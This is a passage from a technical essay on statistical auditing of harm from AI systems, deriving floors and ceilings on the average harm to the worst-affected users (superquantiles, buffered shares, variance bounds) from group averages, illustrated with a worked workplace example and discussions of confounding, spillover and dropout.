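For a particular α, the floor can be exact even when people in the same group differ, provided that no group straddles the cutoff for the worst-affected share. Suppose every translator and every member of the sales staff loses at least one hour, and nobody else loses more than one. The worst-affected fifth then consists of those two occupations. Their average loss is 3 hours, the same as the floor, however unevenly the losses fall within each occupation.

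For the floor to be exact at every α, all within-group spread must be zero. The reason is that the superquantiles for all values of α together determine the whole distribution. Grechuk, Zabarankin and colleagues, in *Buffered and Reduced Multidimensional Distribution Functions and Their Application in Optimization*, state this property for the superdistribution, which is the inverse of the superquantile. So if S_α(H) and S_α(h(X)) are equal for every α, individual harm and group averages have the same distribution, and hence the same variance. But the variance of harm divides into two parts:

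Var(H) = Var(h(X)) + E[Var(H | X)]

The first part is the variance between groups and the second is the average variance within them. If Var(H) = Var(h(X)), the second part must be zero, which means that everyone has exactly their group's average harm. (The argument requires a finite variance, which Kallus assumes throughout.)

In the company, the variance between occupations is 4.24. The total variance, including the hidden losses among office staff, is 8.74, and the remaining 4.5 is variance within occupations. An auditor who has only the group averages can calculate the 4.24 but not the 4.5. The averages therefore give a lower bound on the total variance, but they don't show how far the true total is above it, and they can't recover the distribution of harm. An upper bound requires an assumption about the spread within groups.

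### Other ways of adding up harm

The superquantile is not the only reasonable way to score a population. Some people would add up all the losses and ignore the gains, while others would give large losses extra weight. Because the floor holds for every α at once, Lambros and Melo derive a more general result, their Corollary 2. In terms of harm it reads:

E[c(H)] ≥ E[c(h(X))] for every non-decreasing convex function c

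Here c(H) is an evaluator's rating of how bad a harm of H is. "Non-decreasing" means that more harm is never rated less bad, and "convex" means that each additional hour lost adds at least as much to the rating as the one before. Anyone who rates harm this way will find the individual figures at least as bad as the group averages.

Suppose the evaluator counts hours lost and ignores hours saved, so c(H) = max(H, 0). The group averages give a cost of 0.6 hours per employee, but the true cost, including the losses the averages hide, is 0.95. If the evaluator squares the hours lost, the averages give 2.4 and the true cost is 4.85. In each case, the number from the averages is a guaranteed minimum for the true cost.

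Economists call this relation second-order stochastic dominance and usually state it for benefits, where the group averages dominate the individual figures. In Lambros and Melo's terms, any risk-averse planner would weakly prefer everyone to receive their group's average.

The link with superquantiles comes from the running total in the table above. The total harm of the worst-affected share α, divided by the number of users in the whole population, is α × S_α. Plotting this quantity for α from 0 to 1 gives a curve, and the floor theorem implies that the curve for individual harm is nowhere below the curve for group averages. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński's *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models* uses convex duality to connect such curves with dominance. The first curve is nowhere below the second exactly when the average excess E[max(H − b, 0)] is at least E[max(h(X) − b, 0)]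 for every cutoff b. Any non-decreasing convex cost can be approximated by a constant plus a sum of such excesses with different cutoffs, so the inequality holds for all these costs too.

The true number of people who lose two hours or more may be higher or lower than the number calculated from group averages. Counting these people means scoring each person 0 below two hours and 1 from two hours up. That function jumps at two hours and then stays flat, so it is not convex, and the result for convex functions does not apply.

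### The buffered share

Sometimes an auditor has a particular threshold of harm in mind but no particular share of users. Lambros and Melo mention poverty lines and losses large enough to trigger compensation or regulatory review. For these cases, they use the buffered share, which is the largest share of users whose average harm as a group reaches the threshold.

The idea of buffered probability comes from structural engineering. In *On buffered failure probability in design and optimization of structures*, Rockafellar and Royset (2010) objected that the ordinary probability of failure does not measure how badly a structure fails. They compared two designs that each had a failure probability of about 4.3 in 10,000, but only one could exceed its limit by a large amount. That design had a higher buffered probability, 11.3 in 10,000 compared with 9.65 for the other. Mafusalov and Uryasev extended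 the concept in *Buffered probability of exceedance* (2018).

The buffered share reverses the superquantile, in that the auditor chooses an average harm and calculates the share of worst-affected users who have that average. In the company, the floor is exactly two hours for the worst-affected 30%, so the buffered share of the group averages at a threshold of two hours is 30%. Those 300 people are the 50 translators, the 150 sales staff and 100 engineers who lose nothing. The translators' losses exceed the threshold by a combined 200 hours, which offsets the engineers' combined shortfall of 200 hours.

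Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018), in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*, give a formula that needs no trial and error. For a threshold t between the average harm and the maximum:

buffered share = min over b < t of E[max(H − b, 0)]/(t − b)

For the group averages and t = 2, the minimum is at b = 0, where the formula gives 0.6/2 = 30%.

Lambros and Melo state in Proposition 2 that the buffered share of individual harm is at least the buffered share of the group averages. This follows from the floor. If average harm among the worst-affected 30% by group average reaches the threshold, it must also reach it among the worst-affected 30% of individuals, whose average is at least as high. An auditor of the company can therefore conclude that the worst-affected 30% of employees lose an average of at least two hours a week.

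The group averages do not prove that at least 30% of employees each lose two hours or more. Lambros and Melo incorrectly describe the proposition as guaranteeing that at least this share of the population has a loss as large as the threshold. If every employee loses exactly the average for their occupation, only the translators and sales staff lose two hours or more, and they make up 20% of employees.

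The true number can be much lower. Suppose ten translators and ten sales staff lose 30 hours each, and their colleagues in those occupations lose none. The group averages are still 6 and 2, and the buffered share is still 30%, but only 2% of employees lose two hours or more. To work out the minimum number of people who must lose that much, an auditor needs to know the most hours one person can lose. If nobody can lose more than 40 hours a week, at least seven people (six translators and one member of the sales staff) must lose two hours or more, compared with the 300 implied by the mistaken reading.

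The mistake comes from the direction of another inequality. Rockafellar and Royset note that the buffered probability is never lower than the ordinary probability of exceeding the threshold, and *Minimization of a Class of Rare Event Probabilities and Buffer Probabilities* (2019) states the same result. The buffered share of individual harm is therefore at least as large as both the share of people over the threshold and the buffered share of the group averages, but either of those two can be the larger.

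The overestimate is safe for an engineer, because a bridge that meets a limit on its buffered failure probability also meets that limit on its ordinary one, but an auditor who used it to state how many people were harmed would be exaggerating. Rockafellar and Royset describe the overestimate as usually modest, but in one of their examples, which uses a normal distribution, the buffered probability is 38% and the ordinary one is 16%. Norton and colleagues' formulas imply that for an exponential distribution, the buffered probability is about 2.7 times the ordinary one at any threshold above the mean. For a Pareto distribution, which has a heavier tail, the ratio is 4 when the tail exponent is 2.

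Unlike a headcount, the buffered share also depends on how badly people are harmed. If the translators' average loss doubled from six hours to twelve, the share of employees in occupations that lose two hours or more on average would stay at 20%, but the buffered share would rise from 30% to 45%.

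## When can average responses be read as average harm?

Errors in the group averages carry over into the floor calculated from them. In the company example, translators make up half of the worst-affected tenth, so if an auditor overstates their average loss by two hours, the floor for that tenth is one hour too high. For level harm, the auditor needs only an accurate record of what happened to the users in each group. Averages of effect harm must come from comparing people, which can mislead if users differ from non-users, if one person's use affects another's outcome, or if some people leave before anyone measures their outcomes.

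### Who uses the system

Without random assignment, the auditor must assume that, within each group, no unrecorded factor affects both whether people use the system and how they fare. Statisticians call this assumption "no unmeasured confounding".

Reading average responses as average harm is hard to defend for companion chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a two-wave survey of chatbot users, 439 of whom completed the second wave. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. But a divorce between the waves could cut someone off from friends and also lead them to talk to a chatbot more, so the chatbot may not have caused the lower well-being.

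Suppose that a chatbot has no effect on anyone. In one age group, lonely people have ten bad days a month and everyone else has two. If half of the users are lonely but only a tenth of the non-users are, users average 6 bad days and non-users 2.8. An auditor who didn't record loneliness would wrongly conclude that the chatbot adds at least 3.2 bad days a month, on average, for this group.

The same problem affects audits of the risk scores that courts and banks use. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments under Unmeasured Confounding*, point out that, at a hearing, a judge may learn extenuating facts that never enter the data. Released defendants may therefore differ from detained ones with identical records, and the court can observe whether defendants fail to appear only if they were released.

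### Spillover between users

A randomised experiment can still fail if one person's use changes another person's outcome. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how this can happen on a video platform. The recommender learns from all users together, so what treated users watch can alter the control group's recommendations. Videos that become popular among treated users may also rank higher for everyone. The platform updates its models in batches, which reduces this spillover but does not eliminate it. Because spillover would push the control group in the same direction as the treated group, the paper treats its estimates as lower bounds on the size of the effect.

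Underestimating effects is cautious only when the floor on harm is positive, because shrinking a negative floor raises it toward zero. Suppose spillover halves every measured effect in the company example. The floor for the worst-affected tenth drops from 4 hours to 2, which is still valid. But the overall average rises from −0.4 hours to −0.2, which is above the true value.

An auditor usually wants to know the difference between giving the system to everyone and giving it to no one. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) defines its target for recommendation algorithms this way, and explains that a simple comparison of the two arms is biased when both feed the same pool of data. One experiment it describes assigned whole countries to one arm or the other to limit the effects of contact between users, but this doesn't help if all the countries share one recommender.

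Spillover can also pass through a human decision-maker. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who becomes more or less responsive to AI advice depending on how many earlier cases came with it. One defendant's outcome then depends on what the experimenter assigned to earlier defendants. A standard check for spillover, which reshuffles the data, can miss this effect because reshuffling leaves the judge's average exposure to AI advice unchanged.

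### People who leave

In the first study of *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), 32 people dropped out of a debunking conversation with an AI, 3 dropped out of a conversation on an irrelevant topic, and nobody dropped out of a third condition that used an information list. The researchers kept the dropouts in the main analysis and assumed that their beliefs had not changed. This assumption is cautious in a study of persuasion, but it would be reckless in an audit of harm because a person who left in distress would count as unharmed.

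The researchers also calculated Lee bounds, which drop the most extreme results from the condition that kept more of its participants until both conditions have the same retention rate. The bounds excluded zero for every effect that was significant in the main analysis, though this doesn't account for sampling error. But Lee bounds describe only people who would have stayed in either condition, so they leave out those who quit because of the system.

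Similar dropout rates are only partly reassuring, because different kinds of people may leave each group. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) lost 28 of its 183 participants, about 13% of the chatbot group and 17% of the control group, and analysed the 155 who finished.

People can also stop using a system without leaving the study. Of the 439 participants in *Living with AI Companions*, 108 had stopped using their chatbot by the second wave. The researchers kept them in the main analysis and set their later use to zero. When the researchers excluded them, the direct effects of how intensely people used the chatbot and how much they confided in it became statistically significant, but the directions of the effects and the main conclusions stayed the same. A company that surveys only its current users also excludes people who have quit.

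If outcomes have a known range, the auditor can work out how much the missing ones could change the average. Suppose 100 people are given a system and 80 stay in the study, and those 80 have an average harm of 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. The average for all 100 is between 1.6, if everyone who left scored 0, and 3.6, if everyone who left scored 10. If a control group of 100 has no dropouts and averages 1.5, the average effect is between 0.1 and 2.1. Comparing only the 80 who stayed with the control group would give an estimate of 0.5.

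### Inferring harm from what people choose

Sometimes an auditor has no measure of outcomes, only figures for how many people choose each product. Allen and Rehbeck (2019), in *Identification With Additively Separable Heterogeneity*, prove that an analyst can identify changes in average welfare from such figures without knowing how people's unobserved tastes are distributed. Lambros and Melo use the average change for each group as the input to their floor.

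The method uses what economists call a perturbed utility model. Each person chooses amounts y_j of the available options so as to maximise:

Σ y_j u_j(x_j) + T(y, ε)

Here u_j(x_j) is the part of option j's appeal that depends on recorded characteristics such as price, and T(y, ε) covers the rest of the person's tastes, ε. T doesn't depend on the recorded characteristics, so a price cut adds the same amount to an option's appeal for everyone in the group. In the most familiar case, each person picks one option, and option j's utility is u_j + ε_j.

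Average use of an assistant is enough to calculate how a change in it affects average welfare. Suppose the assistant improves by a tiny amount d. Its users gain d each and non-users gain nothing. The few people who switch to it gain almost nothing, because they were nearly indifferent before. Average welfare therefore rises by d times the share of people who use the assistant. The effect of a large change is the sum of these small steps, which Allen (2017), in *Essays on Identification*, writes as an integral of average demand, much like the textbook calculation of consumer surplus.

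In the logit model, the tastes ε_j follow a particular bell-shaped distribution and are independent across options. If v is the appeal of using an assistant compared with not using it, the share of people who use it is P = e^v/(1 + e^v), and average welfare is ln(1 + e^v), which equals −ln(1 − P). Suppose the monthly price rises from $10 to $20:

| Group | Use it at $10 | Use it at $20 | Average loss per person |
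|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 60% | 40% | $5.00 |
| Professionals | 90% | 80% | $8.55 |

For students, v falls from 0.405 to −0.405, so each dollar added to the price lowers v by about 0.081. Their average welfare falls by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, which is equivalent to losing 0.405/0.081 = $5. The same calculation for professionals gives ln(0.2/0.1)/0.081 = $8.55. Professionals change their behaviour less than students but lose more, because more of them keep paying. If the two groups are the same size, the worst-affected half of all people lose at least $8.55 a month on average. If nobody's tastes changed, the true figure is $10, because 60% of people across both groups keep the assistant and pay the full $10 increase.

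### The conditions on tastes and data

The welfare comparison requires tastes within each group to have the same distribution before and after the change. Suppose employers start to require the assistant in the month the price goes up, so that students' use stays at 60%. The formula would then give a loss of zero, although 60% of students are paying $10 more.

Tastes must also be independent of the recorded characteristics. If a company sets higher prices in cities where people are keener on the product, high prices will appear to reduce demand only slightly, and the auditor will underestimate how much a dollar matters to people.

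Allen and Rehbeck use a symmetry in the model to find out how much each characteristic matters without assuming logit. A small rise in assistant A's appeal affects the use of B exactly as much as an equal rise in B's appeal affects the use of A. If cutting A's price by a dollar lowers B's share by two points, and making B a second faster lowers A's share by one point, then people value a dollar off twice as much as a second saved. This method requires at least two products that people substitute between or use together, each with its own continuously varying characteristic. In the *Supplement to "Identification with Additively Separable Heterogeneity"* (2019), Allen and Rehbeck note that their conditions fail if all the characteristics are discrete or there is too little substitution. The data may then give only a range of possible values.

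Many chatbots are free and differ mainly in yes-or-no features, so this could easily happen. Without prices, the auditor also cannot directly convert the losses into money.

### Usage is not harm

The biggest difficulty for an AI audit is that this model rules out some of the harms the auditor is looking for. The model assumes that people always choose what is best for them, so an extra option can't make them worse off, because they can ignore it. In the logit example, access to the assistant at $10 is worth about $11.30 a month to the average student, and its value isn't negative for any student. An auditor can use the model to find harm from a price rise or a drop in quality, but not from the launch of a new chatbot that nobody has to use.

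Allen himself warns that whether the result can be read as welfare depends on the context. He suggests that if some choices are mistakes rather than expressions of taste, it may be better to multiply each option's appeal by the share of people who choose it. With the same usage figures, this gives the professionals an average loss of $10.71 instead of $8.55. On this reading, all professionals value the assistant equally, at about $27 a month above its original price. The 80% who stay lose $10 each, and the 10% who quit do so by mistake and lose $27 each.

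A person who uses a chatbot compulsively adds to its measured demand just as a satisfied customer does. The survey of companion users shows that continued use and lower well-being can occur together, although it doesn't establish that the use was compulsive. Misinformed users may also be satisfied. Someone who follows wrong tax advice may think the assistant is excellent until they are fined, and may never connect the fine to the advice.

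Choices also don't show the effects on people who didn't make them. An employer decides whether to buy a tool that screens job applicants, but its errors harm the applicants. An experiment on users wouldn't detect this harm either unless it also measured outcomes for the applicants. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) adds that even a study that separates direct from indirect effects on individuals may not measure the collective outcomes that matter.

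For all these harms, records of health, income or errors are better evidence than records of use. Usage data are most trustworthy when people understand a change well, such as a price rise.

### Combining outcomes with the decision to take part

An auditor who has both outcomes and participation records can learn more from the generalised Roy model. In this model, B is the gross benefit of taking part, C is the cost as the person perceives it (effort or discomfort, say), and W = B − C is net welfare. People take part if W is zero or more. Net welfare has the form:

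W = μ(X, Z) − ε

Z stands for recorded factors that make taking part easier or harder, such as setup time, and ε is the person's unobserved reluctance. U is the person's rank in reluctance, from 0 for the least reluctant to 1 for the most. If 60% of people with the same values of X and Z take part, they are the ones with U up to 0.6.

Lambros and Melo's Proposition 3 has two parts. With harm measured as −W, they read:

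S_α(−W) ≥ S_α(−E[W | X, Z])

S_α(−W) = S_α(−E[W | X, Z, U])

The inequality is the familiar lower bound. The equality holds because X, Z and U together determine W, so W doesn't vary among people who share all three values. If the auditor can work out average net welfare at every value of U, they can also work out the whole distribution of net welfare.

Suppose an assistant gives employees an average net benefit of one hour a week, and each employee's difference from that average, ε, is spread evenly between −5 and 5 hours. Net welfare then runs from −4 to 6 hours, and 60% of employees would choose to use the assistant. If the company made it compulsory, the worst-affected tenth would lose 3.5 hours a week on average. The group average alone puts a floor of −1 hour on that loss, which means only that this tenth gains at most one hour on average.

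U cannot be observed, but Heckman, Eisenhauer and Vytlacil (2011), in *Generalized Roy Model and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Social Programs*, explain how to learn about it indirectly from people's responses to incentives. Suppose a slightly easier set-up raises participation from 50% to 51%. The newcomers have a U of about 0.5, and their average benefit is the change in the average outcome divided by 0.01. They were almost indifferent about joining, so their cost is about equal to their benefit. Repeating this at other levels of participation, and for people whose jobs make the system more or less useful, gives separate estimates of benefits and costs. Eisenhauer, Heckman and Vytlacil (2015), in *The Generalized Roy Model and the Cost-Benefit Analysis of Social Programs*, used this approach to estimate the gross benefit and net surplus of going to college without direct data on costs.

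The method needs several conditions:

- The unobserved parts of outcomes and costs are independent of X and Z. (Characteristics that affect both outcomes and costs are exempt, because the analyst can hold them fixed.)
- Something in Z shifts costs continuously among people with the same X.
- Reluctance has a continuous distribution with no gaps, and average outcomes and costs are finite.
- Participation varies over a wide enough range to reach every relevant value of U.

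The last condition, about support, is especially hard to meet here because the people who would lose most from compulsory use are also the most reluctant to participate. To study the worst-affected tenth in the example, the auditor would need incentives strong enough to bring in nearly everybody. If no incentive raised participation above 70%, the auditor could conclude only that each of the remaining 30% would lose at least one hour, the loss of the person at the 70% mark, even though their true average loss is 2.5 hours.

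Gross gains and losses remain only partly known even under ideal conditions. If one employee gains one hour and loses four, and another gains six and loses nine, both have a net loss of three hours. Lambros and Melo's Proposition 4 therefore shows only that the average gross loss among those with the largest gross losses is at least as high as the figure calculated from group averages.

An auditor often cares about the gross effect. Heckman and colleagues' model counts enjoyment as a negative cost, so a student who loses five marks by relying on a chatbot, but enjoys it so much that they would have given up eight marks for it, has a gross benefit of −5 and a net welfare of +3. A school would want to measure the harm in lost marks, and the model doesn't identify the distribution of those losses exactly.

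The participation rule also implies that nobody who joins voluntarily has a net loss. Lambros and Melo suggest using their bounds for participants to find groups whose welfare is likely to decline, but under their rule no such group exists. Heckman and colleagues assume that people know their own benefit, though they extend the results to people who decide based on expected benefits. If users' expectations are wrong, the model can at best recover the welfare they anticipated, not how they actually fared.

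### When the auditor knows only a lower limit

Even if confounding makes the exact group averages unavailable, a floor may survive. Suppose the auditor can show that each group's average harm h(X) is at least some lower limit ℓ(X). Then:

S_α(H) ≥ S_α(h(X)) ≥ S_α(ℓ(X))

The second inequality holds because the superquantile is monotone, meaning that lowering some people's harm without raising anyone's can't increase the average among the worst-affected. The auditor can therefore use the lower limits in the same calculation as before.

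Rambachan and colleagues obtain such limits for yes-or-no outcomes by considering how far the outcome rate could differ between similar people who did and didn't receive the intervention. Among people with characteristics X, let m be the rate observed in recipients and s the share who were not recipients. Let d, which is unknown, be the rate non-recipients would have had with the intervention minus m. If everyone with these characteristics received the intervention, the rate would be m + s × d, so a lower limit on d gives a lower limit on the rate.

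Suppose a lender wants to know what would happen if an automated system gave loans to all applicants. Self-employed people are 20% of applicants. Half of them took a loan in the past, and 12% of those borrowers defaulted. Among the other 80%, four in five took a loan, and 4% of those borrowers defaulted. People without a loan can't default on it, so the risk of default with a loan is also the effect of lending on default. Non-borrowers might be safer than borrowers, since some had better offers elsewhere. If the auditor assumes that non-borrowers' default rate would be at most four percentage points lower than that of borrowers in the same group, the average risk is at least 12% − 0.5 × 4% = 10% for the self-employed and 4% − 0.2 × 4% = 3.2% for the rest. The riskiest fifth of applicants therefore have an average risk of at least 10%.

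The data can't confirm the four points. Rambachan and colleagues argue that lenders can judge such a number more easily than an abstract statistical parameter, because they already work with default rates. When the researchers applied their method to real credit-scoring data, changing the assumption substantially changed the predicted risks and the measured disparities. An auditor can report how strong the confounding must be to overturn a conclusion. In this example, the floor for the riskiest fifth stays at 8% or more unless non-borrowers are more than eight points safer than similar borrowers.

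For harms that can also occur without the system, the auditor needs a lower limit on the rate of harm with the system and an upper limit on the rate without it. Subtracting the upper limit from the lower limit gives a lower limit on the system's average effect.

### Averages built from user reports

Complaints and incident reports are often the only evidence from outside the company, but some groups report harm more readily than others. Suppose 5% of users in each of two groups suffer a harm, and victims report it 40% of the time in the first group and 10% of the time in the second. The report rates are then 2% and 0.5%, so the first group appears to be harmed four times as often even though both groups are harmed at the same rate.

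In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) show what reports can establish if auditors assume a limit on how much groups differ in their reporting. They compare a group's share of reports with its share of users. If the group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users, and it files at most 1.25 times as many reports per harmful event as the population as a whole, then its rate of harm must be at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the overall rate. On real data about mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, their tests identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the data that had first revealed the disparities.

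They also derive a limit on the group's actual rate of harm, but it depends heavily on reporting rates. Suppose a group files 1.5 times its share of reports, and its unharmed members report as often as the average user. If its harmed members report twice as often, half the group must have been harmed. If they report four times as often, the figure is 17%.

A cruder calculation needs no assumption about how many victims stay silent. If every report is true and comes from a different person, the share of users who suffered a harm is at least the share who reported it. Suppose a service has a million users, and wrongful account closures are reported by 2,000 people in a group of 100,000 and by 4,500 of the other 900,000. Then at least 2% of the first group and 0.5% of the rest wrongly lost their accounts, so the tenth of users at highest risk had an average risk of at least 2%. If the worst-affected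 tenth is instead chosen by who actually lost an account, the 6,500 reports together show that at least 6.5% of that tenth did. If up to a quarter of the reports in each group might be false, those two minimums fall to 1.5% and about 4.9%. The reports still don't show which group fared worse, because most victims in the larger group may have stayed silent.

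## What must be assumed to put a ceiling on the harm?

Group averages alone put no ceiling on the harm to the worst-affected users. In the company with four occupations, the worst-affected tenth of the 1,000 employees lose at least four hours a week on average. Suppose the same table recorded dollars instead of hours, so that losses had no natural limit. One of the 500 office staff could lose $10,000 a week while the other 499 gained about $22 each, and the office average would still be a gain of $2. The worst-affected tenth would then lose about $104 on average. If that one person lost a million dollars and the other office staff gained enough to keep the office average at $2, the worst-affected tenth would lose about $10,000 on average.

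Limits such as the number of hours in a week rarely give a useful ceiling. If nobody can lose or save more than 40 hours, about half of each occupation could lose 40 hours while the rest saved 40, with the same averages as before. The ceiling for the worst-affected tenth is then 40 hours, ten times the floor. A useful ceiling requires an assumption about how much effects vary within each group. Kallus proved ceilings under limits on the range of these effects and on their variance. The versions below are in terms of harm.

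### Limits on the range

The simplest assumption is that nobody's harm exceeds the average for their group by more than some amount b. Then:

If H − h(X) ≤ b, then S_α(H) ≤ S_α(h(X)) + b

Nobody's harm is above h(X) + b, so the average among the worst-affected can't be above the superquantile of h(X) + b, which is the floor plus b. If b is 5 hours, the ceiling for the company's worst-affected tenth is 4 + 5 = 9 hours. Theorem 2 in Lambros and Melo gives the same result.

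Kallus showed that no lower ceiling follows from this assumption alone, but the populations that come close to the ceiling are strange. For example, 99% of each occupation could save five hours a week less than their group's average while the other 1% saved 495 hours more, which is impossible because a week has only 168 hours.

A limit in both directions rules out such cases. If |H − h(X)| ≤ b, the ceiling is the superquantile of a population in which half of each group has a harm of h(X) + b and the other half has h(X) − b. The reason is that max(H − c, 0), the excess over a trial cutoff c, is a convex function of H. Its average within a group is therefore largest when everyone is at one end of the permitted range or the other, and the group average fixes how many people are at each end. (The trial cutoff is c from here on because b now stands for the range.)

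With b = 5, in the worst case half of the translators (25 people) lose 11 hours each and half of the sales staff (75 people) lose 7. Together they make up the worst-affected tenth of employees, so the ceiling for that tenth is (25 × 11 + 75 × 7)/100 = 8 hours. The two limits need not be equal. If employees can do up to 5 hours worse than their group's average but up to 15 hours better, then in the worst case three-quarters of each group do 5 hours worse, and the ceiling is 8.5 hours.

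Group averages cannot confirm the value of b. In the earlier example of hidden losses, 50 office staff lost seven hours each in an occupation that saved two on average, a gap of nine hours. An auditor who assumed b = 5 would have been wrong about these staff. The true figure for the worst-affected tenth, 6.5 hours, was below the ceiling of 8 only by luck.

### Why finer groups weakened the ceiling in a simulation

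Lambros and Melo could calculate b exactly in their simulated markets because they knew every person's change in welfare. Here b was the largest gap between any person's loss and the average loss in that person's market. It was about 1.08 with 4 markets and about 2.31 with 48, so the amount added to the floor more than doubled, even though a finer breakdown should tell the analyst more.

This is because a single b has to cover the most extreme person in any group. Some of the simulated markets had almost no spread and others had a lot. Each market had its own utilities, so every additional market was another chance of an extreme gap. Simulating more people per market made almost no difference once the number was moderately large. In this kind of choice model, nobody can lose more than the largest fall in any option's appeal, and a fairly large sample already includes people who lose about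 that much.

Finer grouping can raise b even if the population stays the same. Suppose the company's office staff work on two floors, with 250 people on each, and 49 of the 50 people with hidden losses are on the first floor. The other loses seven hours while everyone else on the second floor saves three, so that floor's average is a saving of 2.96 hours. The largest gap rises from 9 hours to 9.96, and the ceiling for the worst-affected tenth rises from 13 hours to almost 14. Grouping by first language shrinks the gap in this example. The 100 office staff who work in a second language include all 50 people with hidden losses and lose two hours on average, so the largest gap falls to five hours and the ceiling to nine.

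An auditor who has both breakdowns can use the lower ceiling, since both are valid. Giving each group its own limit b(X) often lowers the ceiling further. By the same argument as before, S_α(H) ≤ S_α(h(X) + b(X)). If b(X) is 9 hours for office staff and zero for the other occupations, office staff can lose at most 7 hours each, translators 6, sales staff 2 and engineers 0. The ceiling for the worst-affected tenth falls from 13 hours to 7, close to the true 6.5.

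The earlier price example shows where such limits can come from. If an assistant's price rises by $10 and tastes don't change, nobody can lose more than $10, because anyone can keep the assistant and pay the extra $10. Students lost $5.00 on average and professionals $8.55, so b(X) is $5.00 for students and $1.45 for professionals. The ceiling for the worst-affected half is therefore $10, which is also the true figure. Using a single b of $5.00 for both groups would raise the ceiling to $13.55, more than anyone can lose.

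### Limits on the variance

Kallus regards a limit on the variance within groups as more plausible than a limit on the range, and easier to calibrate. One extreme person forces b up but may hardly change the variance of a large group. If Var(H | X) ≤ σ²(X), then:

S_α(H) ≤ min over c of { c + E[h(X) − c + √((h(X) − c)² + σ²(X))]/(2α) }

The derivation starts by writing the excess max(H − c, 0) as half of (H − c) + |H − c|. Within a group, the average of (H − c)² is at most (h(X) − c)² + σ²(X), so the average of |H − c| is at most the square root of that sum. Putting the resulting limit on the average excess into the superquantile formula gives the ceiling. Kallus used a longer duality argument to prove that the ceiling is also sharp.

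Suppose the standard deviation within every occupation is at most 5 hours. For α = 10%, the best cutoff is close to c = 7:

| Occupation | Share | h − c | √((h − c)² + 25) | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | 5% | −1 | 5.10 | 4.10 |
| Sales staff | 15% | −5 | 7.07 | 2.07 |
| Engineers | 30% | −7 | 8.60 | 1.60 |
| Office staff | 50% | −9 | 10.30 | 1.30 |

The weighted average of the last column is 1.644, so the ceiling is 7 + 1.644/0.2, or about 15.2 hours. In the population that reaches it, the hundred worst-affected employees come from all four occupations. The largest losses, about 17 hours each, are among the office staff, who have the best average.

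A simpler formula, from Kallus's Corollary 3.5, needs no search for a cutoff:

S_α(H) ≤ S_α(h(X)) + E[SD(H | X)]/(2α)

Here SD is the standard deviation. For the worst-affected tenth, the formula gives 4 + 5/0.2 = 29 hours. It follows from the variance ceiling because √(x² + σ²) is never more than |x| + σ, but that step gives up a lot of precision. The table compares all four ceilings, with b = 5 and a standard deviation of 5:

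| Worst-affected share | Floor | One-sided range | Two-sided range | Variance | Simpler formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 11 | 11 | 49.5 | 256 |
| 10% | 4 | 9 | 8 | 15.2 | 29 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 100% | −0.4 | 4.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 2.1 |

When the share is 100% of users, the two-sided and variance ceilings equal the known overall average, but the other two ceilings do not. The variance ceiling rises steeply for small shares because a few people can be very far from the average without adding much to the variance. For the worst-affected 1%, the simpler formula gives a figure above 168 hours, the total in a week.

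The two-sided range ceiling is never higher than the variance ceiling when b equals the standard deviation, because the range assumption is stronger. If everyone is within 5 hours of their group's average, the standard deviation can't be more than 5.

For a single group, the variance ceiling has a simple form, which *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) derives in its survey of worst-case risk:

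S_α(H) ≤ mean + SD × √((1 − α)/α)

At α = 10% the multiplier is 3. Treating the whole company as one group gives two shortcuts. The first uses the total variance, which is the 4.24 between occupations plus at most 25 within them. Its square root is at most 5.41, so the ceiling for the worst-affected tenth is −0.4 + 3 × 5.41 = 15.8 hours. This is only slightly above 15.2, so the group averages contribute little to the ceiling when most of the variance is within groups. The second shortcut splits each person's harm into the group average and the deviation from it. The superquantile of a sum is never more than the sum of the superquantiles, so the ceiling is 4 + 3 × 5 = 19 hours, which is much lower than 29 and just as easy to calculate.

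If harm within each occupation followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5, the worst-affected tenth would lose about 9.3 hours on average, far less than 15.2. An auditor who can justify an assumption about the distribution's shape can lower the ceiling. *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024) derives limits on quantiles for distributions that are symmetric or have a single peak. For the superquantile of a single group at α = 10%, assuming symmetry alone lowers the multiplier from 3 to about 2.2, and assuming a normal distribution lowers it to 1.75. But symmetry is a risky assumption in an audit of harm, because the feared case, in which most people gain a little and a few lose a lot, is asymmetric.

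The hidden losses among the office staff have this lopsided form. Their variance is 9, and the variance in each of the other three occupations is zero. An auditor who knew these four variances would calculate a ceiling of 6.5 hours for the worst-affected tenth, which equals the true figure. The formula's worst case can therefore occur in a set of losses that looks quite ordinary.

### The correlation that no experiment reveals

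For level harm, the variance within groups can be calculated from individual records, but anyone with those records can calculate the superquantile directly and doesn't need the ceiling. If a company published a standard deviation beside each group average, outsiders could calculate the variance ceiling with no further assumption about how much users differ.

Effect harm is more difficult, because its variance within a group depends on how each person's two outcomes are related:

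Var(H | X) = Var(Y(1) | X) + Var(Y(0) | X) − 2ρ × SD(Y(1) | X) × SD(Y(0) | X)

An experiment measures the variance of outcomes among people with the system and among those without it, but not ρ, the correlation between a person's two outcomes among people with the same X. The variance of H is largest when ρ = −1, where its standard deviation is the sum of the two observed standard deviations. Using that sum as σ(X) gives a ceiling that requires no assumption about ρ.

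Suppose that harm in the company is the change in the hours employees need for their weekly tasks, and that in every occupation these hours have a standard deviation of 3 with the assistant and 2 without it. The floor for the worst-affected tenth is 4 hours whatever ρ is, but the ceiling varies widely:

| Assumed ρ | Standard deviation of H | Ceiling for the worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
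| 0 | 3.6 | 11.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.3 |

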